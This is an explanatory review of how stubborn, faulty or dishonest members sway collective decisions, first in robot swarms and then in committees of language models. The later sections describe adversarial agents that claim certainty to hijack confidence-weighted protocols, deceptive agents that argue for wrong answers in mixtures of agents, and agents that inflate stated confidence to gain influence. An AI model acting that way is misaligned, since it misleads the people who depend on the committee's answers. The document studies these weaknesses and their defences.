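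## Robot swarms with stubborn, faulty and lying members

Researchers can program a robot to be stubborn, faulty or dishonest and then repeat the same decision hundreds of times, whereas they can't easily control how confident a person feels or how long a bee dances. Most of these experiments used simulated robots. Most also planted several bad members at once, so the effect of a single one has to be inferred.

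### Zealots against quality

In *The effect of differential quality and differential zealotry in the best-of-n problem*, Prasetyo, De Masi and colleagues (2020) tested how much better an option must be to win when its rival has more zealots. They simulated swarms of 100 and 1,000 robots choosing between two sites by the weighted voter model. The better site's quality ranged from equal to the other's to twice as high. Zealots for the better site made up 1.25 to 5 per cent of the swarm, and the worse site had one to ten times as many. The researchers ran each of the 1,260 resulting settings 100 times.

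When one site was twice as good as the other and each site had zealots making up 5 per cent of the swarm, nearly all the other robots chose the better site. With 25 per cent of the swarm committed to the worse site and 5 per cent to the better one, the swarm stayed split about evenly. With 50 per cent committed to the worse site, most of the swarm supported it.

The results depended on the fraction of zealots and not on the size of the swarm, as the direct-switch equation for the weighted voter model predicts. If zealots advertise a site only for as long as its quality warrants, the equation predicts 54 per cent support for the better site in the case where the simulated swarm split.

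A single robot does less damage in a larger swarm because it is a smaller fraction of the group. According to the equation, a lone zealot for the worse site keeps an average of q_b/(q_a − q_b) other robots committed to that site, whatever the size of the swarm. That is one robot if the better site is twice as good, and 20 if it is 5 per cent better. Twenty robots are a fifth of a swarm of 100 but 2 per cent of a swarm of 1,000. Prasetyo and colleagues didn't test a lone zealot, and every swarm they simulated also had zealots for the better site.

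The researchers suggest that committing some robots to the better site could make a swarm more vulnerable to zealots for the worse one. This is probably because their simulations fixed the ratio between the two groups of zealots, so adding zealots for the better site meant adding even more for the worse one. If zealots for the worse site stay at 25 per cent of the swarm, the equation shows that making another 5 per cent zealots for the better site raises its support from 50 to 54 per cent.

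### A pause before switching

A robot that follows the weighted voter model adopts whatever option it hears next. Under cross-inhibition, the robots' version of bee stop signals, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided. It then broadcasts nothing until it hears another option, which it adopts. Andreagiovanni Reina, who led the study by Zakir and colleagues, says "the key is a moment of indecision" in *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*, an AlphaGalileo press release for the version that *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

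Zakir and colleagues describe the rule with two equations:

da/dt = a(1 − η)(q_a u − q_b b) + η(uη_a − aη_b)

db/dt = b(1 − η)(q_b u − q_a a) + η(uη_b − bη_a)

Here u is the undecided share of the swarm, so a + b + u = 1. The other symbols mean the same as in the direct-switch equation. In the first equation, q_a u is the rate at which each supporter of A recruits undecided robots, and q_b b is the rate at which supporters of B make a supporter of A undecided. The term with η covers asocial updates. An asocial update toward either option makes an undecided robot support that option, or makes a supporter of the other option undecided.

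The pause lets a small lead grow even when the options are equally good. Suppose both have quality 1 and asocial updates favour them equally. If support is tied, the swarm settles with a third of its members behind each option and a third undecided. A slight lead for A then grows at a rate of (1 − η)/3, because A's supporters recruit and inhibit more robots than B's do. Asocial updates shrink the lead at a rate of η/2. The two rates are equal when η is 0.4, so below that level a tie breaks in favour of one side. With direct switching and equal qualities, a lead doesn't tend to grow, and any asocial influence pulls the swarm back towards an even split.

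### One zealot under cross-inhibition

Asocial updates that favour both options equally are very different from a zealot that always backs B, the worse option. The equations can also describe a single such zealot if η = 1/N, η_a = 0 and η_b = 1. The table shows the share of the other members that ends up supporting A when A has quality 1 and B has 0.92. These figures are calculated from the equations, and Zakir and colleagues did not report them.

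| Group size | Direct switch, any start | Cross-inhibition, even start | Cross-inhibition, 65% start with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| 30 | 57% | 0% | 96% |
| 50 | 74% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 99% |

In groups of 50 or more, cross-inhibition almost removes the zealot's influence. In a group of 30 that starts evenly split, cross-inhibition increases it, because the zealot decides which way the tie breaks and everyone then follows. The effect reverses at a group size of about 35. Real groups near that size would show either effect, because they are subject to chance, which the equations leave out.

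An early lead for the better option makes a big difference. With cross-inhibition, a group of ten that starts with 65 per cent support for the better option ends up with 85 per cent. But in groups of seven or fewer, the lone zealot wins everyone over regardless of initial support. A designer of a small committee therefore shouldn't assume that cross-inhibition will protect the group, particularly if its members begin with no clear preference.

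### A hundred simulated robots and fifty real ones

Zakir and colleagues compared the two rules in simulated swarms of 100 robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. They ran 50 simulations for each level of disturbance, each covering nearly two hours of simulated time. The asocial updates came from private discovery, in which a robot occasionally ignores its neighbours and adopts the colour of the tile beneath it. In the main comparison, 52 per cent of the tiles were red and 48 per cent blue, a quality ratio of 0.92.

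With direct switching, the swarm held a stable majority for red only when η was at most about 0.05. On an easier floor, with 55 per cent red tiles, the limit was about 0.1. With cross-inhibition, the swarm reached a clear majority up to an η of about 0.4 if robots became undecided after privately discovering a conflicting colour, as in the equations. If they instead switched at once to the colour they had discovered, the limit fell to about 0.17.

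These limits describe how well the swarm agrees, even if the majority is for the wrong option. If all the zealots back an option of quality 0.92 against one of quality 1, the equations allow a lasting majority for the better option only while zealots make up less than about 14 per cent of the group, rather than 40 per cent.

The physical trials used 50 Kilobots, small and inexpensive robots that move at about a centimetre per second and exchange infrared messages over about 10 centimetres. Half started out supporting red and half blue. A trial ended when 70 per cent had supported the same colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The researchers tested each rule with quality ratios of 0.66 and 0.92. The better option was favoured by either 50 per cent of the tiles, which made private discoveries neutral, or 30 per cent, which made them misleading. They ran 24 trials, three in each of the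 eight conditions. Some robots got stuck near the walls at times, but the outcomes broadly followed the trends in the models and simulations.

The disturbance in the Kilobot trials was private discovery, and no robot lied or refused to listen. Private discovery is equivalent to zealots and altered messages only mathematically, in that all three enter the equations in the same way. Zakir and colleagues warn that this equivalence holds for the average behaviour of a large swarm and may hide differences that matter in small or spread-out ones. Any robot can make a private discovery anywhere on the floor, but a zealot is always the same robot, and with a communication range of 10 centimetres it may keep influencing one neighbourhood while the rest of the swarm never hears it. The trials also had an η of 0.05, which in a swarm of 50 corresponds to two or three zealots rather than one.

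### Deadlock and confident mistakes

The two rules fail differently. Direct switching tends towards deadlock. At a quality ratio of 0.92 and η = 0.05, the simulated swarm split evenly when about three-quarters of private discoveries favoured the worse option. Zakir and colleagues compare this deadlock to a denial-of-service attack, which stops a computer system from responding.

A deadlocked group can look accurate if it acts on the first large majority it sees. Zakir and colleagues counted a run as correct if 75 per cent of the swarm supported the better option at some point within the time limit. With weak disturbances, a swarm using direct switching stayed near a slim majority for the better option and occasionally drifted past 75 per cent by chance. Those runs counted as correct, although the swarm would soon have drifted back.

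Cross-inhibition tends to fail by reaching a firm majority for the wrong option. Without disturbances it has two stable outcomes, unanimous support for A or for B, and an unlucky start can lead to the worse one. This happens less often in larger swarms, where chance has less effect. Cross-inhibition is also faster than direct switching, and its decision time hardly changes between 50 and 400 robots, whereas direct switching slows as the swarm grows.

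Adding more options makes both rules less reliable. In the models with two, three and five options, direct switching lost much of its agreement even when η was below 0.1. Cross-inhibition kept similar agreement up to an η of about 0.15, but the η at which it too deadlocked fell with each added option.

Which failure is worse depends on who acts on the decision. If a human operator reads the swarm's opinions, a slim majority is a useful warning that the choice is difficult or that something is wrong. If the robots act on their own, such as when choosing which chemical spill to contain first, long indecision may do more harm than picking the second-best option. In a small, evenly divided group, cross-inhibition helps a lone liar more, because a firm majority gives nobody a reason to recheck the decision.

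### When a disturbance helps

Moderate disturbance can make cross-inhibition more accurate. As η rises, a majority for the worse option becomes unsustainable before a majority for the better one does, because the better option's supporters recruit faster. A swarm that has settled on the worse option then shifts to the better one.

In the equations, with a quality ratio of 0.92 and asocial updates that favour neither option, this happens at an η of about 0.33. The better option then has about 68 per cent support, and about a quarter of the swarm is undecided. That support is below the 75 per cent that Zakir and colleagues required for a correct decision, and more disturbance only weakens the majority, so a designer who wants both accuracy and broad agreement has to compromise.

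This benefit requires disturbances that are neutral or favour the better option. A zealot for the worse option has the opposite effect, because it makes a majority for the better option harder to sustain and leaves a majority for the worse one in place. Equal numbers of zealots on both sides can help, however. Prasetyo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the better site changed during the experiment. The swarm switched to the new best site only if it contained a small and equal number of zealots for each site, because the zealots kept advertising the site that everyone else had abandoned.

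### Contrarians, waverers and sects

*Keep calm and vote on* (Canciani, Talamali and colleagues, 2019) tested three kinds of attacker in simulated swarms of 100 robots. A contrarian supports whichever option is less popular among its neighbours, which slows the decision. A "wishy-washy" robot changes its opinion at every step and can prevent any decision. A "sect" is a group of zealots who all promote the same inferior option. The swarms chose between two, four or six options and reached a decision when 80 per cent of the robots agreed.

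The attackers also exaggerated. Honest robots sent messages more often when their option was better, but an attacker sent one at every time step regardless of its option's quality, which amounted to reporting the highest possible quality.

Under most of the rules, five zealots were enough to make a swarm of 100 choose an option only 40 per cent as good as the best of four. This is far more damage than the direct-switch equation would suggest for such a large gap in quality. One likely reason is that Canciani and colleagues' honest robots started without an opinion and had to find the options first, while the zealots could begin advertising straight away. The honest supporters of the best option may therefore have been too few, and have appeared too late, to outweigh the zealots.

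Two rules resisted the sect best. In both, a robot followed the majority of the messages it received, but one used direct switching and the other used cross-inhibition. A lone zealot can rarely supply most of the messages a robot receives. Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers*, likewise found that robots are usually more robust to zealots when they pool many neighbours' opinions. Listening to more neighbours requires more resources, but only part of the swarm has to do it.

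Cross-inhibition did better against contrarians than direct switching, and combining it with the majority rule did best. Canciani and colleagues tested this in 20 trials with 50 Kilobots. Some trials included five contrarians, and the results agreed with the simulations. Physical swarms have therefore been tested with deliberately disruptive members, but these contrarians slowed the swarm down rather than promoting a favoured option.

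Another kind of attacker broadcasts the opposite of the truth. In *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022) trained simulated robots to adjust how much weight they gave to each opinion they received. This did not work significantly better than a fixed rule that gave each new message a weight of 10 per cent and the robot's running estimate 90 per cent. Wise and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule may already protect the robots, since no single message can change their estimates much. The rule alone would not stop a robot that keeps sending the same message.

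### Robots with faulty sensors

A robot can also misreport because its sensor is wrong. Khaluf (2022), in *Robot Swarms Decide under Perception Errors in Best-of-N Problems*, simulated 210 robots choosing between two sites, one of them 25 per cent better. Some robots were accurate, some overestimated quality and some underestimated it. The error was the same size as the true difference between the sites, so a robot that overestimated the worse site judged it to be as good as the better one. Each robot reported its measurements as numbers and averaged the reports it heard for each site.

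When errors affected only the worse site, swarms without overestimating robots always chose correctly. A swarm with 70 robots of each kind chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, and one with no accurate robots and equal numbers of the other two kinds did so 27 per cent of the time. The success rate didn't fall steadily as overestimating robots were added. Two swarms with only 30 of them chose correctly 53 and 57 per cent of the time, so small differences between mixes probably mean little.

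One overestimating robot would have almost no effect here. If a robot receives ten reports about the worse site and one is too high by the full difference in quality between the sites, the average rises by only a tenth of that difference. To close the gap by itself, the faulty robot would have to inflate its report by ten times the difference. A broken sensor may not produce an error that large, but a lying robot could, unless the rule caps reported values.

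Khaluf also had robots classify themselves as accurate or inaccurate by comparing their measurements with their neighbours'. Other robots then gave half as much weight to those that classified themselves as inaccurate. In the equal mix, this raised the swarm's accuracy from 67 to 77 per cent when errors affected only the worse site, but lowered it from 64 to 60 per cent when they affected both. One reason was that robots reclassified themselves as accurate after enough interactions. When Khaluf removed that rule and gave inaccurate robots no weight, the swarm was right every time.

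That result depended on a large and honest swarm. With 210 robots in equal groups, 99 per cent classified themselves correctly, but with 30 robots only about 40 per cent did. A liar would have no reason to label itself inaccurate, so the method works against faulty robots but not lying ones.

### A robot that overrates its own sensor

Khaluf's robots reported quality. In Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, robots also reported confidence. They had to estimate what fraction of a floor was black, using sensors that sometimes saw the wrong colour. A robot whose sensor is right with probability p for both colours, and which has seen n black tiles out of t, corrects for its expected errors like this:

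estimate = (n/t + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

Each robot then shares this estimate along with a confidence proportional to (2p − 1)², which the others use to weight the estimate in their average. A robot with a perfect sensor gets the most weight, and one whose sensor is no better than a coin flip gets none. The method worked well when robots had correct values for their own accuracy. In simulated swarms of 100, all robots eventually settled within a tenth of the range from the right answer, even if their sensors were right only about two-thirds of the time.

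Chin and colleagues left for future work the case of robots that are mistaken about their own sensors, but the formulas let us calculate what one such robot could report. Suppose 95 per cent of the floor is black, and a robot's sensor is right 55 per cent of the time but the robot believes the figure is 95 per cent. It sees black about 54.5 per cent of the time, barely corrects for sensor error, and reports that 55 per cent of the floor is black, with 81 times the confidence it should have.

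If the faulty robot averages with nine robots whose sensors are right 75 per cent of the time, the group's estimate falls from 95 to about 86 per cent. In Chin and colleagues' task, robots had to choose one of ten equal ranges, so the faulty robot would tip the group from the highest range to the next one down. In a group of 100, the estimate would fall only to 94 per cent and the choice would stay the same. The robot's overconfidence distorts both its own estimate and the weight that others give that estimate, so it can tip the group without lying.

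### Robots that claim perfect quality

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, tested robots that deliberately inflate their quality reports. They simulated 20 robots on a floor with 34 per cent black tiles and 66 per cent white. The honest robots had to agree that white was more common. Up to nine of the 20 were Byzantine robots, which always voted for black and claimed that its quality was 1.0, about three times the true value.

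The researchers compared three rules. In two of them, the weighted voter model and the majority rule, robots conveyed quality by how long they broadcast. With average timings, an honest supporter of black would broadcast about a quarter of the time, while a robot claiming a quality of 1.0 would broadcast half the time. In the third rule, direct comparison, robots sent the quality figure itself and switched only if a neighbour's figure was higher than their own.

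Without Byzantine robots, direct comparison was the fastest and most accurate of the three rules. It also gives a false number the most direct advantage, because an honest measurement on this floor is unlikely to beat a reported 1.0. A white supporter that meets the liar switches to black, but it then measures black itself, gets about 0.34, and switches back when it meets an honest white supporter. With three to five Byzantine robots, the runs that ended correctly took especially long because the liars kept winning over some of the honest robots but not all.

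Under the voter and majority rules, the swarm did worse than chance with even a few Byzantine robots. Strobel and colleagues stopped each run when all the honest robots first agreed. They report that the swarm would always have ended up with the wrong colour if the runs had continued. This fits the theory that a lone zealot can outlast any temporary agreement.

These robots were both stubborn and dishonest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their inflated reports from the effect of never changing their opinions. The researchers also didn't vary how much the robots exaggerated. A cleaner test would have one robot inflate the quality it reports by different amounts while still revising its opinion like the others.

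### A shared record and its blind spot

Strobel and colleagues then gave the swarm a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can secretly alter. A program stored on the blockchain applied the decision rule and recorded each robot's new opinion. If a robot voted for a colour other than its recorded opinion, the program ignored its votes from then on. The program also limited how many votes a robot could cast between updates.

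This helped a great deal under the voter and majority rules. A Byzantine robot that the rule had assigned to white revealed itself by voting for black, and the program never excluded an honest robot. The swarm performed above chance for almost every number of Byzantine robots tested.

Direct comparison remained vulnerable to false measurements. A robot that claims 1.0 never receives a higher figure, so the rule lets it keep supporting black. Its votes always match the record, so the blockchain program, which can only detect broken rules, cannot detect the false measurement. Detecting that would require some check of the floor itself.

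*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) examines robots that average their estimates. A single stubborn robot can draw all of these estimates to its own value. The usual defence is to have each robot discard the F highest and F lowest values it receives, where F is the number of bad robots it expects. This fails if there are more than F bad robots. A single robot can also get around it by inventing extra identities, so a group that limits each member's influence also has to know how many members it has.

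Blockchains require a lot of communication, storage and computation for simple robots. In the 2018 simulations, a message grew from 2 or 4 bytes to about 160, and the record reached up to 10 megabytes in 15 minutes. The robots also had to solve computational puzzles to add entries and wait for their updates to appear. Wise and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit the limited hardware of most swarms. Robohub's *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023) describes later experiments in which swarms of real and simulated robots used blockchain tokens to neutralize harmful members without human help.

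## Committees of language models with one dishonest or overconfident member

The simulated robots that claimed perfect quality for black tiles kept meeting others that had measured the floor. Members of a language model committee often have nothing comparable to measure, so they answer from what they know or can work out. When one member reports complete confidence in a wrong answer, the others can either compare that confidence with their own or judge the answer on its merits. The damage depends largely on which of these the committee's rule requires.

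### Turning a stated figure into a weight

*ReConcile* (2023), which mainly used three different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, converts each model's stated confidence into a weight before adding up the votes. To find how many cautious votes one vote at full confidence counts as much as, divide the weight for 1.0 by the weight for the cautious figure.

How the program converts reported figures into voting weights can decide the outcome, as two made-up examples show. If it used the figures unchanged, a member claiming 1.0 would have 1.25 times the weight of a member claiming 0.8. If it converted 1.0 to 1 but 0.8 to only 0.4, the ratio would be 2.5. In a committee of three, one member outvotes two others who agree only when this ratio is above two, so a liar claiming 1.0 against two members claiming 0.8 would win only under the second conversion.

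Spreading the weights out has the same trade-off as using log-odds. It lets a confident expert outvote two hesitant colleagues, but it also lets any member outvote them by reporting a confidence of 1.0.

On seven benchmarks of commonsense, mathematics and logic, *ReConcile* did better than single models and earlier debate protocols built on the same models. The largest gains came from combining different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

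In other committees, the members do the weighting themselves. Each model receives the other members' answers with the figures attached and determines how much weight to give each answer. This works only if the figures are informative and the models use them sensibly.

### What confidence adds when every member is honest

Models can learn both to report their confidence accurately and to judge when to follow a more confident peer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a small model debate questions for five rounds, then took a majority vote. In another version, they first trained the model to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10. The training rewarded right answers, high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones, so it also encouraged the model to learn when to follow a more confident copy. The table shows average accuracy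 across their six benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate without confidence | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary debate did worse than voting straight away, and much of the benefit of confidence training came from reversing that loss. Compared with a plain vote, confidence training gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama on a set of graduate-level science questions, and there was no gain on one commonsense test.

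Some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than from confidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer from a set without using confidence figures. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the version that used confidence scored higher by an average of 2 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. Weighting by confidence therefore helped only modestly when every member was honest, though it may help more in committees whose members differ more in ability than five copies of one model.

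In the theory behind the method, each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer. Whenever it hears an answer, it adds one to that answer's tally, and the larger the tally, the more likely it is to give that answer next time. If 80 per cent of the answers are right, on average 80 per cent of the additions are too, so discussion leaves the group's expected accuracy unchanged. If the copies add each answer's confidence rather than adding one, the tallies move towards the right answer, provided that right answers come with higher confidence on average.

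A single liar can break that condition. For example, four honest copies might each be right 80 per cent of the time and report a confidence of 8 when right and 6 when wrong, while a fifth is always wrong and always reports 10. The liar gives more than half of the wrong answers and raises their average confidence to 8.2. Right answers then receive 63 per cent of the total weight, slightly less than the 64 per cent they would get if every answer counted equally. If the fifth member were wrong just as often but reported 6, right answers would receive 70 per cent.

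### Confidence rises even when the group is wrong

Without special training, a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) carried out 7,300 runs, typically with three, five or seven agents, on tasks ranging from medical questions to programming. In most of the non-programming tasks, the agents answered separately in the first round, then read one another's answers, confidence and explanations for up to four more rounds. No agent was told to deceive the others, yet just under half of all runs ended with a wrong answer.

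In runs that ended correctly, average confidence rose by 5.5 percentage points between the first round and the last, to 93.1 per cent. In runs that ended incorrectly, it rose by 10.5 points, to 89.3 per cent. The agents must therefore have started at about 88 per cent in the correct runs and 79 per cent in the incorrect ones. Discussion shrank the gap from about 9 points to less than 4, which suggests that a committee should record its members' confidence before they start talking.

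With the final figures, a simple sum of confidence would hardly differ from a majority vote, because 23 members with the average confidence of a successful run would carry about the same weight as 24 members with the average confidence of a failed run.

Agents that changed their answers also became more confident, by 10.6 points in runs that ended correctly and by 7.4 in runs that didn't. A member that persuades another to adopt a wrong answer can therefore gain a supporter that sounds more confident than before. A large enough rise in confidence would have spread the liar's answer to all seven agents in the ring.

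Nearly all of these models were overconfident. If every member inflates its confidence by the same factor, the factor cancels out when the committee adds up the figures and compares the totals. A member that exaggerates much more than the others is a greater danger to the committee.

The speed of agreement was a better guide than the figures to whether a group was right. Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for groups that took longer. One liar would also find it hard to fake early agreement, because a liar can prevent unanimity but can't create it when honest members disagree.

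Pitre and colleagues advise against relying on stated confidence to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. In their results, groups without a dishonest member still ended up with a wrong answer about one time in eleven when the initial majority was right.

A lone dissenter had little success in these discussions, even when it was right. In groups of three, correct minority answers prevailed in 8 per cent of debates and lost in 11 per cent. In groups of seven, they prevailed in 2.5 per cent and lost in 18 per cent. Larger groups therefore gave a lone dissenter less influence, as they do under plain majority rule, and lost correct answers as a result. Giving confident members extra weight is an attempt to recover those answers.

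### When the most confident answer wins

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CP-WBFT, a protocol that takes that idea further than most. Each agent first compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The protocol then selects the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

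Averaging alone lets one member that reports 1.0 beat any number that report 0.95. The first stage makes the result more lopsided, because the others change their answers before the final count. If six honest agents report 0.95 and all of them can hear a liar that reports 1.0, all six adopt the liar's answer, and someone who saw only the final answers would find no sign of disagreement.

Zheng and colleagues did not test a committee with one dishonest or overconfident member. In their main experiment, six of the seven agents were "Byzantine" only because they ran on a weaker model, and the prompt for the mathematics questions asked every agent to assess its confidence honestly. Each task had only ten questions. In the mathematics test, an average of between four and five of the seven agents were right before they communicated, so the faulty agents posed little threat.

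The researchers had also put the same questions to the same models without asking for confidence, which allows a rough comparison. Across seven arrangements of the network, the group answered the mathematics questions correctly an average of 96 per cent of the time with stated confidence and 79 per cent without. On questions that tested whether a model would answer a harmless request that sounded dangerous, the group was right 29 per cent of the time with stated confidence and 50 per cent without.

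CP-WBFT used each agent's confidence figure as a weight in both tasks, but the figure measured something different in each, which may explain part of the difference. For the safety questions, each agent was asked how sure it was that it *should* answer, not how likely its response was to be right.

A second version of the protocol derives confidence from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes an answer, instead of asking the agents for a figure. It averages the activations over the words of the answer, and a simple classifier trained on earlier right and wrong answers converts the average into a confidence score. On new examples, the classifier correctly judged about 85 per cent of mathematics answers and at least 93 per cent of safety answers.

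With these scores, the group's answer was right on all ten questions in every network, even though only one of the seven agents was right at the start. Ten questions is a small sample. A method that is right three times out of four would answer ten in a row correctly about once in 18 attempts. But the result shows how much power the protocol gives the member with the highest score. In a complete network, all six other agents switched to the correct agent's answer. In a chain, only two did, but the protocol still selected that answer because it had the highest average score.

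A wrong member with the highest score would have had the same power. A score read from activations is harder to fake, since a member can't raise it just by writing a bigger number. But the committee's operator needs access to every model's activations, which is impossible when a member runs on someone else's computer and sends only text.

### One agent that always claims certainty

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the version with stated confidence against an agent that lied about its confidence. Their main committees had four agents on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary. The adversary sent an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and reported a confidence of 1.0 every time.

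The table shows average accuracy before and after six rounds of CP-WBFT in a network where every agent is connected to every other. AIME is a mathematics competition for school students, and MATH is a collection of competition problems.

| Test | All seven agents | Four stronger agents | Two weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 69.0% → 14.3% | 85% → 17% | 72% → 17% |
| AIME 2025, all 30 problems | 61.9% → 0% | 78% → 0% | 62% → 0% |
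| MATH, 100 problems | 52.7% → 42.3% | 81% → 50% | 23% → 49% |

The averages for all seven agents appear to include the adversary, which was almost never right, so accuracy among the six honest agents on the commonsense questions fell from about 81 to 17 per cent. On MATH, sharing answers lowered the stronger agents' accuracy by 31 points and raised the weaker agents' by 26, so the average understates the loss among the stronger agents.

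Under CP-WBFT, an agent adopts an answer because its sender is more confident, so the adversary didn't need a plausible argument. A reply to the wrong question can be adopted as easily as a subtle mistake. The tests therefore measure the weakness of the rule more than the models' ability to recognise nonsense.

The rule's treatment of ties may explain why MATH accuracy didn't fall to zero. An agent switches only to a neighbour that is *more* confident, so a cautious honest agent that reported 0.97 would have adopted the adversary's answer, but one that also reported 1.0 would have kept its own. If several honest agents report 1.0 for the same answer, that answer ties with the adversary's on average confidence and wins because it has more supporters. Models that often claimed certainty on MATH problems would have resisted the adversary in this way.

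If this is right, better calibration could make a committee using CP-WBFT easier to exploit. A well-calibrated agent rarely reports a confidence of exactly 1.0, so a liar who does will usually outrank it. Zhu and colleagues' training would improve an honest committee, but under this rule it could also remove the overconfident claims that offset the liar's.

The exact figures are uncertain because, with 30 questions, chance can easily move a result by 10 percentage points in either direction, though it can't explain a fall from 81 to 17 per cent. Lee and colleagues also ran larger tests with small Qwen models. Average accuracy in the complete network fell from 56.6 to 45.5 per cent on 500 mathematics problems, and from 46.7 to 34.7 per cent across five full commonsense benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed on one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, but fell from 68 to 44 per cent on a test of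 whether one sentence follows from another.

Adding honest members gave little protection. In a separate test on 30 of the MATH problems, a committee of seven with one adversary chose correctly 33 per cent of the time. A committee of nine, with two more of the stronger agents and still only one adversary, had the same success rate, as the averaging rule predicts.

Adding more adversaries did no obvious extra damage. The committee's success rate rose from 33 per cent with one adversary to 43 per cent with two and 60 per cent with three, as the researchers replaced the two weaker agents in turn. Thirty problems are too few to conclude that extra liars help, but the results fit the idea that a single liar can already do most of the harm under this rule.

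### A stronger model and three liars

The newest model in these tests was GPT-5.6-sol. Lee and colleagues tested it on problems from HMMT-25, another mathematics competition, in a committee of four honest agents and three adversaries. The four honest agents each answered every problem correctly on their own, but after CP-WBFT they were right on only 10 per cent.

The test shows that ability doesn't protect agents that have to give up their answers whenever another member claims to be surer. A simple majority vote would have been right every time, because the four honest agents always agreed on the right answer and would have won by at least four votes to three. The test doesn't show what a single adversary could do to GPT-5.6-sol, because three of the committee's seven members were adversaries.

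Lee and colleagues did not report how a plain majority vote would have done at the start in the committees with a single adversary, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the commonsense questions. The majority would have been right 85 per cent of the time if the four stronger agents always gave the same answer and so decided the vote, and about 91 per cent if all six honest agents made their mistakes independently. CP-WBFT was right on 17 per cent of the questions. Lee and colleagues' alternative, in which agents score one another's answers for themselves, was right on 83 per cent.

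The researchers also didn't run the same committees with a seventh agent that reported its confidence honestly, so nobody can tell exactly how many decisions the adversary tipped. The main cause was almost certainly the high confidence it reported, though. Under the rule, hardly any agent would have had a reason to adopt the same irrelevant answers if the adversary had sent them with a confidence near zero.

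### Persuasion without numbers

A committee can give one member a lot of influence even if its members exchange no numbers. In a mixture of agents, language models are arranged in layers, and the models in each layer read what the previous layer wrote. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, mostly studied mixtures of seven models. Three models respond to the question, three more read those responses and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the second set of responses and gives the committee's answer.

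One of their tasks used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The aggregator couldn't see the passages and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. Truthful agents knew the right answer and supported it without stating it outright. A deceptive agent argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

In the worst case the researchers found, each agent had only part of the passage and the deceiver sat in the second layer. Making one truthful agent deceptive cut accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent, not far above the 37.9 per cent that the aggregator scored without help. The deceiver therefore tipped about half of the committee's decisions. This comparison has the honest control that the CP-WBFT tests lack, because nothing else changed.

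The aggregator read the arguments of only three of the seven agents, and one of those three was the deceiver. The other two argued for the right answer and would have won a vote two to one, but the aggregator had no rule for counting votes. It weighed the arguments, and the deceiver's influence came from how convincing its argument was. Limiting the confidence that a member can report would not help, because no member reported any.

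Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from the deceiver's misleading argument rather than from the loss of its share of the passage. When Wolf and colleagues removed both the argument and that share, accuracy rose by 45 points, to within about 3 points of the fully truthful committee's accuracy.

A single deceiver did much less damage when every agent had the whole passage. Wolf and colleagues also tested a mistaken agent, which was given the wrong answer as the correct one and argued for it without trying to discredit the alternative. The table shows the committee's accuracy in both cases for aggregators of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

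| Llama aggregator | All truthful | One mistaken agent | One deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 98% | 92% | 72% |
| 70 billion | 97% | 96% | 88% |
| 405 billion | 99% | 98% | 92% |

With the two larger aggregators, one sincerely mistaken agent hardly lowered the committee's accuracy, while a deceptive one lowered it by 7 to 10 points. The mistaken agent still based its case on the passage, which usually supports the right answer better, whereas the deceptive agent could make things up. In the worst case, where the agents held different parts of the passage, removing a mistaken agent raised accuracy by 26 points, possibly because the other agents had not seen the text it was describing.

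The second task was to answer 805 open-ended requests. The researchers used a judge model to compare each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and adjusted the committee's win rate for answer length. The truthful committee's win rate was 49.2 per cent. When one second-layer agent became deceptive, the rate fell to 37.9 per cent, about the same as that of the committee's 70-billion-parameter aggregator working alone.

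That deceiver ran on the 405-billion-parameter model, the largest in the committee. A smaller deceptive model in the same position lowered the win rate by only 4.5 points, and it took two deceptive agents in the second layer to do as much harm as the single large one. A larger aggregator had helped with the reading questions, but it didn't help on this task. It gave better answers when every agent was truthful, but one deceptive agent hurt its performance about as much as it hurt a smaller aggregator's.

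## Rewards that make honest confidence the best report

The adversary in Lee and colleagues' committees claimed certainty because the researchers had programmed it to. An agent with no hostile instructions may do the same if reporting higher confidence brings it more influence or work. Even a well-calibrated agent that knows it has a 60 per cent chance of being right can gain by reporting 90 if the group follows whoever sounds surest. A group that eventually learns the right answer can counter this by rewarding members according to how well their reports match that answer.

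### The Brier score

Suppose a member reports a probability r that its answer is right, and let y be 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. One common version of the Brier score pays:

score = 1 − (r − y)²

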